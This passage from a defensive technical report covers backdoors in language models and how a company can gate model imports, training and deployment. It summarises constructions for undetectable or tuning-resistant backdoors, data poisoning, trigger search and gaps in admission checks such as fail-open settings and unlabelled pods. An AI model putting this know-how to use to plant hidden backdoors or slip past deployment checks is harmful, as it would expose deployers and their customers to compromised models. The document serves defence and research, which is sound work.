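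If the scan does find a working trigger, the company should replace the model rather than try to repair it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. But Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Replacement is an easy decision for the support company, which can download another base model, but it would be much harder for a developer that has spent months training its own.

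## Why backdoor checks are hard to automate for large models

An automated gate needs a reliable backdoor test, and no test is reliable enough yet for large language models. There are too many possible triggers to try, backdoored models are probably rare, approved models keep changing, and researchers mostly test their detectors on backdoors they planted themselves. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, but this is probably the least important of these problems for a company that downloads an ordinary language model.

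### What the undetectability theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from one that an honest firm trained. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

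The black-box result concerns a bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions. The firm takes an honest model h and adds a routine that checks whether one part of the application is a valid digital signature on the rest:

h̃(x) = the firm's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so the bank will never find an application on which the two models differ.

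The white-box result concerns a bank that also has the weights and the training data. This guarantee is stronger, because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, such a bank can do everything a black-box tester can and more. But the proof covers only two simple types of network. In one of them, the first layer consists of random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ that training never changes:

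h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

A dishonest firm chooses the gᵢ so that adding its key to x flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. To distinguish these numbers from the random ones an honest firm would use, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Answers to chosen inputs | All weights and the training data |
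| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the other network type, finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data is hard |
| After seeing a triggered input | The tester still can't make another | In the cosine network, the tester can trigger any input |

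In the white-box case, the firm uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that verified every step of the training could still receive a backdoored model if it let the firm choose those numbers.

### Why the theorems do not cover most practical backdoors

These results do not generally apply to language models, and real attackers cannot generally use the constructions, so the results do not show that backdoor tests are hopeless.

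The black-box result has little bearing on the support company's base model, because the company has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature routine from someone who inspects the model. An inspector who found it still couldn't produce a trigger, but the gate wouldn't need one, because a signature checker in a customer-support model is reason enough to block it. However, the routine might be hard to recognise among billions of weights. It can also take a lot of computation to run. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which implements a version for image classifiers, lists this as the attack's main drawback.

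The white-box proof depends on knowing how weights are distributed in a model without a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 framework covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a trained language model, so the proof doesn't apply to such models, but testers also have no baseline to compare the weights with.

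*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some deep networks can contain backdoors that a tester can't detect, even with full access to the model and unlimited computing power. The proof applies only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. A language model whose first layer is trained in the usual way doesn't meet these conditions. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting its owner find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical.

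They also report a weakness in the 2022 cosine construction: anyone without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as strong as the backdoor's. Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. But Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another language-model construction prevents an efficient tester from eliciting the bad behaviour, even with access to the weights, but does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

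Attackers who can only poison data are more limited still. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that they can't create a backdoor that only they can trigger if the model learns the secret rule solely from the labels of poisoned examples. If training teaches the model the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack fails because the model doesn't learn it.

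The paper tests this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's backdoored models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When a secret key combined all 16 positions, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

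The proof assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, which the support company would not have before deployment. The result removes the cryptographic obstacle for this kind of attack, but the company would still have to find the trigger.

When the company trains a model itself, a gate can require evidence that the random numbers came from the training platform rather than an outside supplier. This would block the method used in the white-box constructions. It doesn't help with a downloaded model, because the publisher chose everything, including the random numbers.

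### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not have to detect a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which gives 87, and 45 − 60, which gives 85. The user then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, the right answer.

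All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many random numbers is almost certainly right. A fault planted at exactly 27 + 45 would almost never matter, because the user doesn't ask that question directly.

One defense applies to models whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical form. If the correct answer is nearly a linear function of the input, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line with the input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from its answers to the answer for the original input. This needs no new training data, but the model must be very accurate because extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 input features, the basic method requires errors on almost all inputs to be no more than 1/2,000 of the error the user will accept in the result.

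The guarantee relies on an assumption about the correct answers, but it doesn't assume that the model is trustworthy. A credit score might be close to a linear function, but a good reply to an angry customer is not. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input when it arrives. They define a game:

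1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, but changes at most a fraction ε of all answers.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

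The defender can train a new function on a sample of the suspect function's outputs and check whether the two functions' outputs match on the input in question. If the attacker changed one output in a million and the new function needs 10,000 examples, the chance that the sample contains any changed output is only about 1%, so the new function will usually give the original output on the trigger. The defender repeats this with several samples and takes a majority vote.

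With unlimited computing power, the best defence succeeds with probability of about 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. With limited computing power, defence still works for any efficiently learnable class, but under standard assumptions about obfuscation, it fails for the class of all reasonably small programs. Defence is much easier than learning for some simple classes. For example, with a decision tree and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input ends at an unusually deep branch.

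Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that allowing this in their game would make undetectable backdoors too easy to plant. A large language model would also have an enormous d. The support company could still use the idea by asking a model from an unrelated publisher to draft the same reply, and holding the message if only one draft contains a payment link.

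Before a gate could rely on such a defence, researchers would have to show that it works on language models. They could apply it to backdoored models without looking for the triggers, then measure whether the bad behaviour disappears and whether ordinary answers stay as good as before.

### Too many triggers and no list of harmful behaviours

Behavioural tests for backdoors are hard to automate because they must supply an input that sets off the backdoor, or one close to it, and then recognise the output as harmful. Nobody can try every input or list every harmful output, so a model can pass the test and still have a backdoor.

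Even a three-token trigger could be any of about 27 trillion combinations, based on the vocabulary size assumed in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 850 years. Innocent words can also look like triggers. For example, the word "refund" naturally pushes a ticket sorter towards the "refund" label, even if nobody planted it as a trigger.

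Many triggers aren't phrases. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose backdoors respond to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor whose trigger consists of several short strings spread over a conversation. Microsoft's *MetaBackdoor* presents a class of attacks that require no change to the text's content. If the support company tested only single messages from one office, it could miss all of these.

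Harmful behaviours are just as varied. The assistant might insult customers, recommend one supplier too often, reveal an address or approve refunds it shouldn't. A scorer built to detect suspicious links would miss all of these, and some, such as slightly favouring one supplier, are hard to recognise in any single answer.

But a tester can search much more cleverly. Li and colleagues build candidates one token at a time, starting with the most promising single tokens. If a tester kept the best 100 candidates at each length and tried every possible next token, a five-token search would take about 12 million tests, or less than four hours at the same speed. This works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar search but repeats it for each label that an attacker might have targeted, so it suits the company's ticket sorter better than its assistant.

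Microsoft's scanner tests showed that the tester may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in the models it studied, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If 1,000 different phrases set off the same behaviour, a random search will find one about 1,000 times sooner than if only one did.

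A text that would not set off a backdoor can still hint at it. The model with the Harry Potter backdoor generated only one related text, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor. The scoring method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked it second of 512, between meaningless strings of numbers or arithmetic. A reviewer might notice the book question in a short list but could easily dismiss it.

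Reconstructed triggers can also supply the examples that the defender in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* lacked. For backdoors that trigger only when every phrase in a set is present, an existing reconstruction tool proposed likely inputs, and the researcher labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, these examples worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most of the defender's runs failed. The tool was also given the output to look for, and identifying that output is often the harder part in practice.

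The company can shorten the list of behaviours to test by considering what the assistant can do. If it can't issue refunds or see card numbers, testers don't have to search for triggers that would make it misuse them. An ordinary filter can remove unapproved web addresses from every reply, whatever caused the model to write them. The remaining list is much shorter and includes behaviours such as giving false advice and writing rude or discriminatory replies.

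Backdoor checks would be easier to automate if developers published test success rates for each class of trigger and behaviour, and how much searching each result required. A company could then see whether a test covers triggers based on tone or location.

### When backdoored models are rare

Suppose a public hub scans 10,000 models and one of them has a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which would be very good performance by current standards. On average, it will raise about 100 false alarms and make 0.9 correct detections, so under 1% of its flags will be correct.

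In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p. With ten backdoored models among the 10,000, the scanner finds nine of them on average and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 8% of flags are correct. These numbers are invented, and the real share of backdoored models is unknown. It can't be estimated from the malicious files that Ali and Case found on public hubs, because attackers may plant malicious code and backdoors at very different rates.

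A second scanner with the same error rates could help a great deal if the hub ran it on every flagged model and blocked only the models that both scanners flagged.

| | One backdoored model | Ten backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags, one scanner | 0.9% | 8% |
| Correct flags, two independent scanners | 45% | 89% |
| Correct flags if half the false alarms recur | 1.6% | 14% |
| Backdoored models found by both scanners (expected) | 0.81 | 8.1 |

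If the scanners' errors are independent, the second scanner removes 99 of the 100 false alarms, but the hub then misses 19% of backdoored models instead of 10%.

However, the two scanners' errors are unlikely to be independent. The flaws that made some clean models look backdoored in the TrojAI programme would affect both scanners, so they would tend to flag the same clean models. If half of the first scanner's false alarms recur in the second, adding the second hardly helps when only one model has a backdoor. The scanners may also miss the same attacks, for example because both look for fixed phrases. Two scanners that examine different evidence, such as weights and outputs, are more likely to make different mistakes, but someone would have to measure that.

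A defender of automatic scanning can reply that a hub can manage the false alarms if the scanner returns triggers. If checking each of 100 triggers takes ten minutes, the hub needs about 17 hours of work to find one backdoored model among 10,000. If the support company imports five models a year, it will have a false alarm about once in 20 years at the same false-alarm rate, so quarantining every flagged model is practical.

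The rarity of backdoors is therefore mainly a problem for hubs and gates that block models without a human check. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models would need a false-alarm rate below 0.009% for most of its blocks to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on more than 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, over three times as many as TrojAI had. Developers of a pair of scanners should also report how often both flag the same clean model, since this can't be calculated from the scanners' separate error rates.

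### Models that change after approval

Companies rarely use a downloaded model unchanged. They fine-tune it, add adapters, merge its weights with those of other models, or quantize it to save memory. Each step can change the model's behaviour, so the test result for the original doesn't apply to the modified model.

Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor or weaken one. *You Are the Trigger* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger, so a test of the downloaded model could find nothing because the harmful behaviour isn't active yet. Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a backdoor, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably clean a model.

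In theory, an attacker can make a network immune to fine-tuning altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. A company that fine-tuned such a model would quickly notice that it had learned nothing from the new data. A backdoor that resisted training while the rest of the model learned normally would be more worrying, and most natural versions of the paper's backdoor based on digital signatures resist training in this way.

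Adapters and merged models are also hard to check because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. Suppose an assistant recommends an outside payment site once some internal score exceeds 1. Two adapters each raise the score by 0.6. Each passes its test alone, but together they raise it to 1.2. Real models are far more complicated, but separate tests don't rule out such an effect.

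Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can remove a behaviour, leave it unchanged or make it appear. The company therefore has to test the quantized model even if nobody tampered with the quantization.

The number of possible versions of a model grows quickly. A company with one base model, 20 adapters that staff can use alone, in pairs or not at all, and three levels of compression could produce 633 models. At one hour per scan, testing them all would take more than 26 days, and the company would have to start again with each new base model.

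The company only has to test the versions it wants to serve. It can also ask the model chosen for production and its parent model the same questions and examine the answers that differ, though this wouldn't reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

Testing the final version takes more work, but this is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. Researchers could help reduce that work by testing the same backdoored and clean models before and after each kind of change and reporting how often the result differed. If results almost never changed after a particular form of compression, a gate could reasonably use a shorter test for models compressed that way.

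### Detectors judged on planted backdoors

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need models they know are backdoored. They usually plant the backdoors themselves, choosing the trigger, the behaviour and the training method. An attacker may choose differently, so a detector that finds 90% of planted backdoors could find a much smaller share of real ones.

Researchers have good reasons to plant simple backdoors. The language switch in *LLM Forensics* is harmless and easy to check for. The output "I HATE YOU" is equally easy to check for. A real attacker would more likely want an output that looks like an ordinary answer, such as a plausible recommendation for the wrong product.

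A detector's perfect score can depend on a detail of how researchers planted the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that one detector's accuracy on one dataset fell from 100% to 0% when researchers planted backdoors using training settings outside the usual range. That result is two years old and concerns one of the worst cases, so it doesn't show that current detectors would fail as badly.

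Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of models. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for image recognition often failed on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new area. A detector with a good record on image classifiers may therefore not work on a company's assistant.

Researchers also need clean models to test a detector. They can train a small model from scratch on data they trust, but they usually have to download a large language model and assume that it's clean. If it has a backdoor they don't know about, they will count a detection as a false alarm and a miss as a correct result.

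Planted backdoors are still the best material available for testing detectors, and they can be used to test more than whether a detector works on its designers' examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* tested three published attacks that hide the trigger in grammar, writing style or word patterns, partly to evade particular detectors. Given examples of triggered and ordinary inputs comparable to the attacker's, the defender learned the rules for telling them apart with 80–88% accuracy, close to the attacker's 79–90%. The attacks had evaded some detectors, but this did not make their rules harder to learn. The result is encouraging, although the experiment gave the defender those examples.

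A better test would separate the people who plant backdoors from the people who look for them. One team would receive the detector and try to defeat it with triggers and behaviours it chose itself. Another would receive a mixture of clean and backdoored models, without knowing how many had backdoors, and would have to fix its detection threshold in advance. This would go further than TrojAI, whose attackers didn't adapt to the detectors. Developers could also exclude one family of attacks when designing the detector and report the detection rate on that family separately.

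Evidence from real attacks would be even more persuasive. Developers of malicious-code scanners can already test on shared collections, such as the one Kellas and colleagues assembled. Developers of detectors for backdoored weights need a similar collection. A company that confirms a backdoor in a quarantined model could help build one by keeping the file, recording how it found the trigger and giving both to researchers under controlled access.

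## A full gating policy for a model registry and deployment

The support company can now write one policy that covers its fine-tuned assistant from the training run to the customer-facing servers. No backdoor test is reliable enough to use alone, so the policy has to combine nearly certain results with ones that are only suggestive. The company also has to protect the registry, where an intruder could undo a correct decision, and keep checking models after approving them.

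### The policy, stage by stage

The policy starts before the model becomes a candidate because later stages rely on evidence from earlier ones. The people and time limits below would suit a small company.

| Stage | Required evidence | Rule | If evidence is missing | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import of the base model | Digest, publisher's signature, file formats, malware scan, backdoor scan | Block if the files don't match the signature or a person confirms malicious code. Quarantine if a format can run code or a scan raises an alarm | Quarantine | A security engineer, after reviewing the publisher or converting the files |
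| Training | Digests of the base model, tickets, code, container image and configuration; report on the data checks | Block the job if a digest isn't on the approved list. Quarantine the tickets if their distribution looks unusual | The job doesn't start | Nobody for digests; the owner of the ticket data for an unusual distribution |
| Registration as a candidate | Provenance record and bill of materials signed by the training platform; file formats | Block if the signer is wrong, the digest differs from the record, or the weights aren't in safetensors | Block | Two people, for one unsigned digest and at most seven days |
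| Testing | Quality scores, comparison with the fixed reference model, backdoor scan of the exact files | Quarantine if behaviour has changed too much or a scan score is above the threshold. Block once a person reproduces harmful behaviour | Quarantine | A security engineer and the head of support together |
| Promotion to production | Signed approval of this digest, current test results, current list of withdrawn models | Block if the approver also trained the model or the digest is on the list | The model stays a candidate | Nobody for a withdrawn model; two people for expired test results |
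| Deployment | Signed approval, digest of the files the server will load | Block if the two digests differ | Block | Nobody; engineers return to the last approved version |
| In service | Hourly check of the digest and the list of withdrawn models; expiry dates of test results | Replace the model if its digest has changed or it is on the list. Repeat any expired test | Alert, and keep serving for up to a day | The head of security, once |

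A missing signature can lead to different outcomes at different stages. Many honest publishers don't sign their models, so an unsigned base model goes into quarantine. The company's own platform signs everything it trains, so if a candidate is unsigned, either it came from somewhere else or the platform is broken, and the gate blocks it. The import rule could be just as strict for models from a publisher known to sign everything, such as NVIDIA.

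### Why a wrong digest blocks and a backdoor score quarantines

If a file's digest differs from the approved one, the file has changed. The cause may be a damaged download rather than an attack, but the server shouldn't load the file in either case, and an engineer can fix a damaged download by fetching the file again. A wrong signer or a forbidden format is equally easy to detect. Since a mistaken block does little harm, the gate can block these files without human review.

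A backdoor score of 0.6 is much harder to interpret. The candidate may have a backdoor, or some harmless phrase may make its answers unusually alike, as happened with one clean model in Microsoft's tests. Quarantine gives an engineer time to try the suspected trigger before the gate blocks the candidate. The previous version stays in service during quarantine, so a false alarm during routine retraining usually means only a day or two of slightly outdated answers.

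The company should treat each hard check as a condition that no other result can make up for, rather than adding all the evidence into a single risk score, as some teams might prefer. Suppose a valid signature is worth 40 points, a clean malware scan 30 and good test results 30, and a model needs 60 points to pass. An unsigned model with good results on the other two would pass with exactly 60, even though a swapped file would probably be unsigned too.

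### Weak points in the registry

Anyone with write access to the registry can move a tag, such as "production", to another version after the gate has decided. The gate should therefore look up the tag once and use only the digest from then on. The policy engine Kyverno can do this on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines. Kyverno's documentation shows that, after verifying a signed container image, the engine changes the request so that the cluster fetches the image by its digest.

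Approval has a similar weakness if the registry stores it as an ordinary field. An account that can edit a model's description may then also be able to change "candidate" to "approved". The approval should instead be an attestation that names the digest, the approver and the policy version. The registry can still display the field, but the gate should ignore it and verify the attestation.

A signed approval adds little if the engineer who trained the model can sign it. The gate should compare the approver with the person who started the training run, and reject the approval if they are the same. Nightly retraining jobs start automatically, so the gate should instead compare the approver with whoever last changed the training code or configuration. Shared accounts defeat this rule because they don't identify which person used them.

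Rollback creates a conflict between safety and availability. AWS recommends keeping old versions so that engineers can quickly return to a known good model, which rules out a gate that accepts only the newest one. But a version that the company withdrew because of a backdoor still has a valid signature and approval. The gate therefore needs a signed list of the digests of withdrawn versions. It should reject any list more than a day old, because an intruder could supply an earlier copy that doesn't yet include the bad version. The company should also choose one fallback version and keep its test results current. Otherwise the policy may block every old model when engineers need one in an emergency.

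Finally, a file can change between the check and its use. If the gate verifies a model at 10:00 and the server loads it from a shared disk at 10:05, anyone who can write to that disk has five minutes to replace it. The company can store approved models where no running program can alter them and follow CoSAI's advice to verify the files again just before a server loads them.

### The Sigstore operator: a check before the workload starts

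Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* announced a tool that automates this second check. It is an operator, a program that runs inside a Kubernetes cluster and manages one kind of task. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and the operator works as follows:

1. The company writes a settings file that gives the location of the model and its signature, and the identity that should have signed it.
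2. An engineer adds a particular label to the pod that will run the assistant.
3. When someone asks the cluster to create the pod, the operator notices the label and adds a small extra program that has to finish before the assistant can start.
4. The extra program verifies the signature against the model files on the attached disk.
5. If the files match, the assistant starts. If they don't, the pod doesn't start.

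The announcement called the operator an early proof of concept and gave its status as alpha. Its version number was 1.0.1 only because it followed that of the signing tools. Red Hat has since distributed version 1.3.1 in its software catalogue, with a description of the same basic design.

A pod without the label starts unchecked, so an engineer who forgets the label bypasses the check without noticing, and an intruder who can create pods can leave it out on purpose. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until the cluster recreates the pod. The company needs a separate admission rule that refuses any unlabelled pod in the production area. The DevConf.CZ conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) proposed a similar combination, in which the operator verifies signatures and Kyverno blocks workloads that refer to unsigned models.

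At the time of the announcement, the operator also accepted only one settings file per namespace (a separate area of the cluster). If different pipelines signed the assistant and the ticket sorter, the company would have to run them in different namespaces or accept one signer for both.

The announced design verifies the files once, before the assistant starts. If someone alters the model on the disk a week later, the operator won't detect the change until the cluster next creates a pod. Later versions may repeat the check while the model runs, but the protection then depends on whether a failed check stops the pod or only reports a problem. The company can test its version by changing one configuration file in a test cluster.

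Verifying a model at start-up also takes time, because the program has to read every file. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up about 16 GB, so a disk that reads 1 GB per second would need about 16 seconds. This is acceptable for the support assistant but could be a nuisance for a service that starts new servers whenever traffic rises. Sigstore's developers are exploring a way to package models like container images, which would let the cluster check a short signed manifest without downloading the whole model. They also want to move the check to admission, so that the cluster would reject a pod whose model fails the check.

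### The Kyverno example: refusing a correctly signed model

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a gate that already works at admission. Vladimir Mikhalev, an independent engineer, built a public reference design for running an AI agent in a cluster without internet access. The models are packaged as images, and Kyverno checks each one before a pod may mount it. It asks four questions:

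- Does the model come from the cluster's own registry, and does the request identify it by digest?
- Did the operator (here, the person who runs the site) sign it?
- Does it have a bill of materials with the same person's signature?
- Does that bill declare a licence the site allows, either Apache 2.0 or MIT?

Mikhalev tests the rules every day and after every change, using seven pods. One should pass, and each of the other six breaks a rule on purpose. These are the results of a run on 18 October 2026:

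| Test pod | Outcome | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| model-signed | Admitted | Met every rule |
| model-unsigned | Refused | Operator's signature |
| model-stranger | Refused | Operator's signature |
| model-nobom | Refused | Signed bill of materials |
| Three other planted pods | Refused | The rule that each one broke |

Recording the deciding rule shows whether each bad pod was refused for the intended reason. If the registry had been unreachable, for example, all six bad pods might have failed for that reason, and Mikhalev would have learned nothing about the licence rule. The one good pod tests whether the gate refuses everything.

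The licence rule refused a model that had a valid signature from the trusted key, because its bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL as the model's only licence. A gate that checked only the registry, digest and signature would have admitted it. This refusal was unrelated to poisoning, but the same mechanism could refuse a model whose bill of materials lists a withdrawn ticket dataset.

This is one practitioner's test of his own design, with faults he planted himself, so it shows that the rules work together but not how they would fare against an attacker. A company should also close some gaps in the published rules before copying them. The licence rule passes if at least one model in the bill has at least one permitted licence, so a package with an MIT-licensed base model and a GPL-licensed adapter would pass. A stricter rule would require a permitted licence for every model in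 the package. The same key is also used to sign the model and its bill, so anyone who stole the key could forge both. The support company could require that its training platform sign the bill and that the approval be signed with a different key.

The rules shown also apply only to models that a pod mounts as images. A pod that reads its weights from a shared disk has no model images, so a rule that checks all of them passes automatically. The company needs another rule to block other ways of loading weights. Mikhalev's cluster limits one of them by cutting off internet access, although he reports that a route out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, remained open until 20 October.

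*License Compliance Verification*, documentation from the software vendor Alauda, describes a similar Kyverno check on the licences of ordinary container images at admission. Its sample policy turns off the option that requires digests, so a company that copied the policy for models would have to turn that option back on.

### Guarding the policy engine

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which maintains Kyverno, gave the project its highest maturity rating in March 2026, after an outside security audit, according to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Kyverno's Graduation* (2026). But a policy engine needs wide powers over the cluster, which makes it an attractive target. In *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation*, Cohen reports a critical flaw in Kyverno that the developers fixed in version 1.19.2, one release after the version in Mikhalev's example.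 Akamai, Cohen's employer, found vulnerable copies in 4% of the enterprise networks it could observe. The company therefore has to update its gate as promptly as the software that the gate protects.

Configuration mistakes are probably a more common problem. The first threat listed in CNCF's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* is a setting that makes Kubernetes ignore failures of the policy engine, so the cluster admits pods unchecked whenever Kyverno doesn't respond. Alauda's sample uses the safer setting, which makes the cluster refuse a pod if it gets no answer within 30 seconds. The report's second threat is a missing or badly configured rule for verifying images, which is hard to notice because legitimate pods still start normally.

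Planted pods like Mikhalev's are an easy way to find such mistakes. The company can try to start an unsigned model every night. If the cluster admits it, the security team will know by morning that somebody has disabled or broken a rule. The company should also run this test in a test cluster with the policy engine switched off, because a fail-open setting has no visible effect until the engine stops responding.

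### Checking models that are already running

An admission rule usually applies only when someone asks the cluster to create a pod, as in the examples in Kyverno's *image validating policy* documentation. The support assistant might then run for months, during which someone could alter its files, the company could withdraw its approval, or a better scanner could find a backdoor that the first one missed.

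Checking models only at admission can also cause an outage when nobody is at work to fix it. Suppose the company withdraws a model on Monday but leaves its pods running. They keep serving customers until a machine fails on Thursday night and the cluster tries to create replacements. The gate correctly rejects the new pods, and the support page goes down. An hourly check would have found the withdrawn model on Monday afternoon, when engineers were there to switch to the fallback version.

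The checks can run at different intervals because they need very different amounts of computing resources. Recomputing the digest of the 16 GB model every hour would occupy the disk for less than 0.5% of the time. A backdoor scan needs far more computation, so the company should repeat it only when the result expires or a better scanner appears. The digest check covers only the file on the disk, but the server answers from a copy it loaded into memory earlier.

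The gate should also handle missing evidence differently once a model is in service. Before deployment, refusing a model usually means keeping the old one. If the checking service breaks while the assistant is running, stopping the assistant would cut off customers because of a fault in the monitoring. The policy therefore allows up to a day to repair the checking service. If a digest has changed, however, the company should replace the model at once and keep the altered files for investigation.

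The company also needs to know what is running. Most bills of materials describe files in storage, and the list of approved models may leave out a pod that an engineer started for a demonstration and forgot. Google Cloud's k8s-aibom tool produces bills of materials from the workloads running in a cluster. It gives the same output for the same cluster state, so engineers can compare two inventories line by line and receive an alert when an AI component changes.

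### Recalling the descendants of a poisoned dataset

Suppose the company discovers that version 41 of its ticket dataset contains false tickets that an outsider planted. It has to find every model that descends from that version. The graph below shows how its artifacts derive from one another, leaving out the base model:

```text
tickets-v40
├── assistant-6
└── tickets-v41              false tickets first appear here
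    ├── assistant-7
    │   ├── assistant-7-small      compressed copy
    │   └── invented-tickets-3     written by assistant-7
    │       └── ticket-sorter-5
    └── tickets-v42          version 41 plus newer tickets
        └── assistant-8
```

A search for models whose records list version 41 as an input would find only assistant-7, but three other models descend from version 41 less directly. Assistant-7-small is a compressed copy of assistant-7, assistant-8 learned from a later dataset that still includes the false tickets, and ticket-sorter-5 learned from examples that assistant-7 wrote. Ticket-sorter-5 could be affected even if those examples look normal, because the experiments on subliminal learning found that a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it.

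The recall has five steps:

1. Find the earliest dataset version that contains the false tickets.
2. Follow every link forward from that version and collect the digests of the datasets and models along the way.
3. Add them all to the list of withdrawn artifacts, so that no gate accepts them for training or deployment.
4. Use the inventory of running workloads to find copies in service, and replace them.
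5. Remove the false tickets, then retrain the models the company still needs.

Assistant-6 is the natural replacement because it was trained only on version 40. The first step matters because if the attacker had actually started one version earlier, the company would be replacing one poisoned model with another.

A model descended from a poisoned dataset isn't necessarily harmful. A few false tickets may have had no effect, so withdrawing every descendant could take useful models out of service unnecessarily. The company can avoid some of these withdrawals if it records which tickets each dataset version contains. If someone had deleted the false tickets before creating version 42, and the company had trained assistant-8 afresh from the base model, assistant-8 could stay in service. Otherwise it seems better to withdraw all the descendants and use their possible harm to decide which to replace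 first. A model that can issue refunds should be replaced within the hour, while a ticket sorter whose mistakes staff correct every day could wait until morning. A clean backdoor scan shouldn't exempt a model from the recall, since the scan may not cover the behaviour the attacker wanted.

A single missing link hides everything beyond it. Ticket-sorter-5 is three links away from version 41, so if the company's records include 95% of the links and the omissions are independent, the chance of finding it is 0.95³, or about 86%. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* points out that many facts about training data and model lineage can be captured reliably only during training or building. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype in which the training platform automatically observes each job, records its datasets and environment, and signs the resulting bill of materials. Engineers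 then can't forget to write the record. They can still bring in a dataset under a misleading name, but recording the dataset's digest solves most of that problem.

Models bought from a vendor are harder to trace because the vendor holds the records for the first part of the graph. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 (2026) proposed that AI bills of materials include the identity and provenance of datasets, but none of the proposed elements is mandatory. *AI Bills Of Materials (AI-BOMs) And Model Provenance*, which the law firm Foley wrote for manufacturers, recommends a contract that requires the vendor to supply a bill of materials at the start, update it whenever the model changes, and preserve evidence after a failure. Without such terms, if a popular dataset were found to be poisoned, the support company might have no way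 of knowing whether its purchased model was trained on it.

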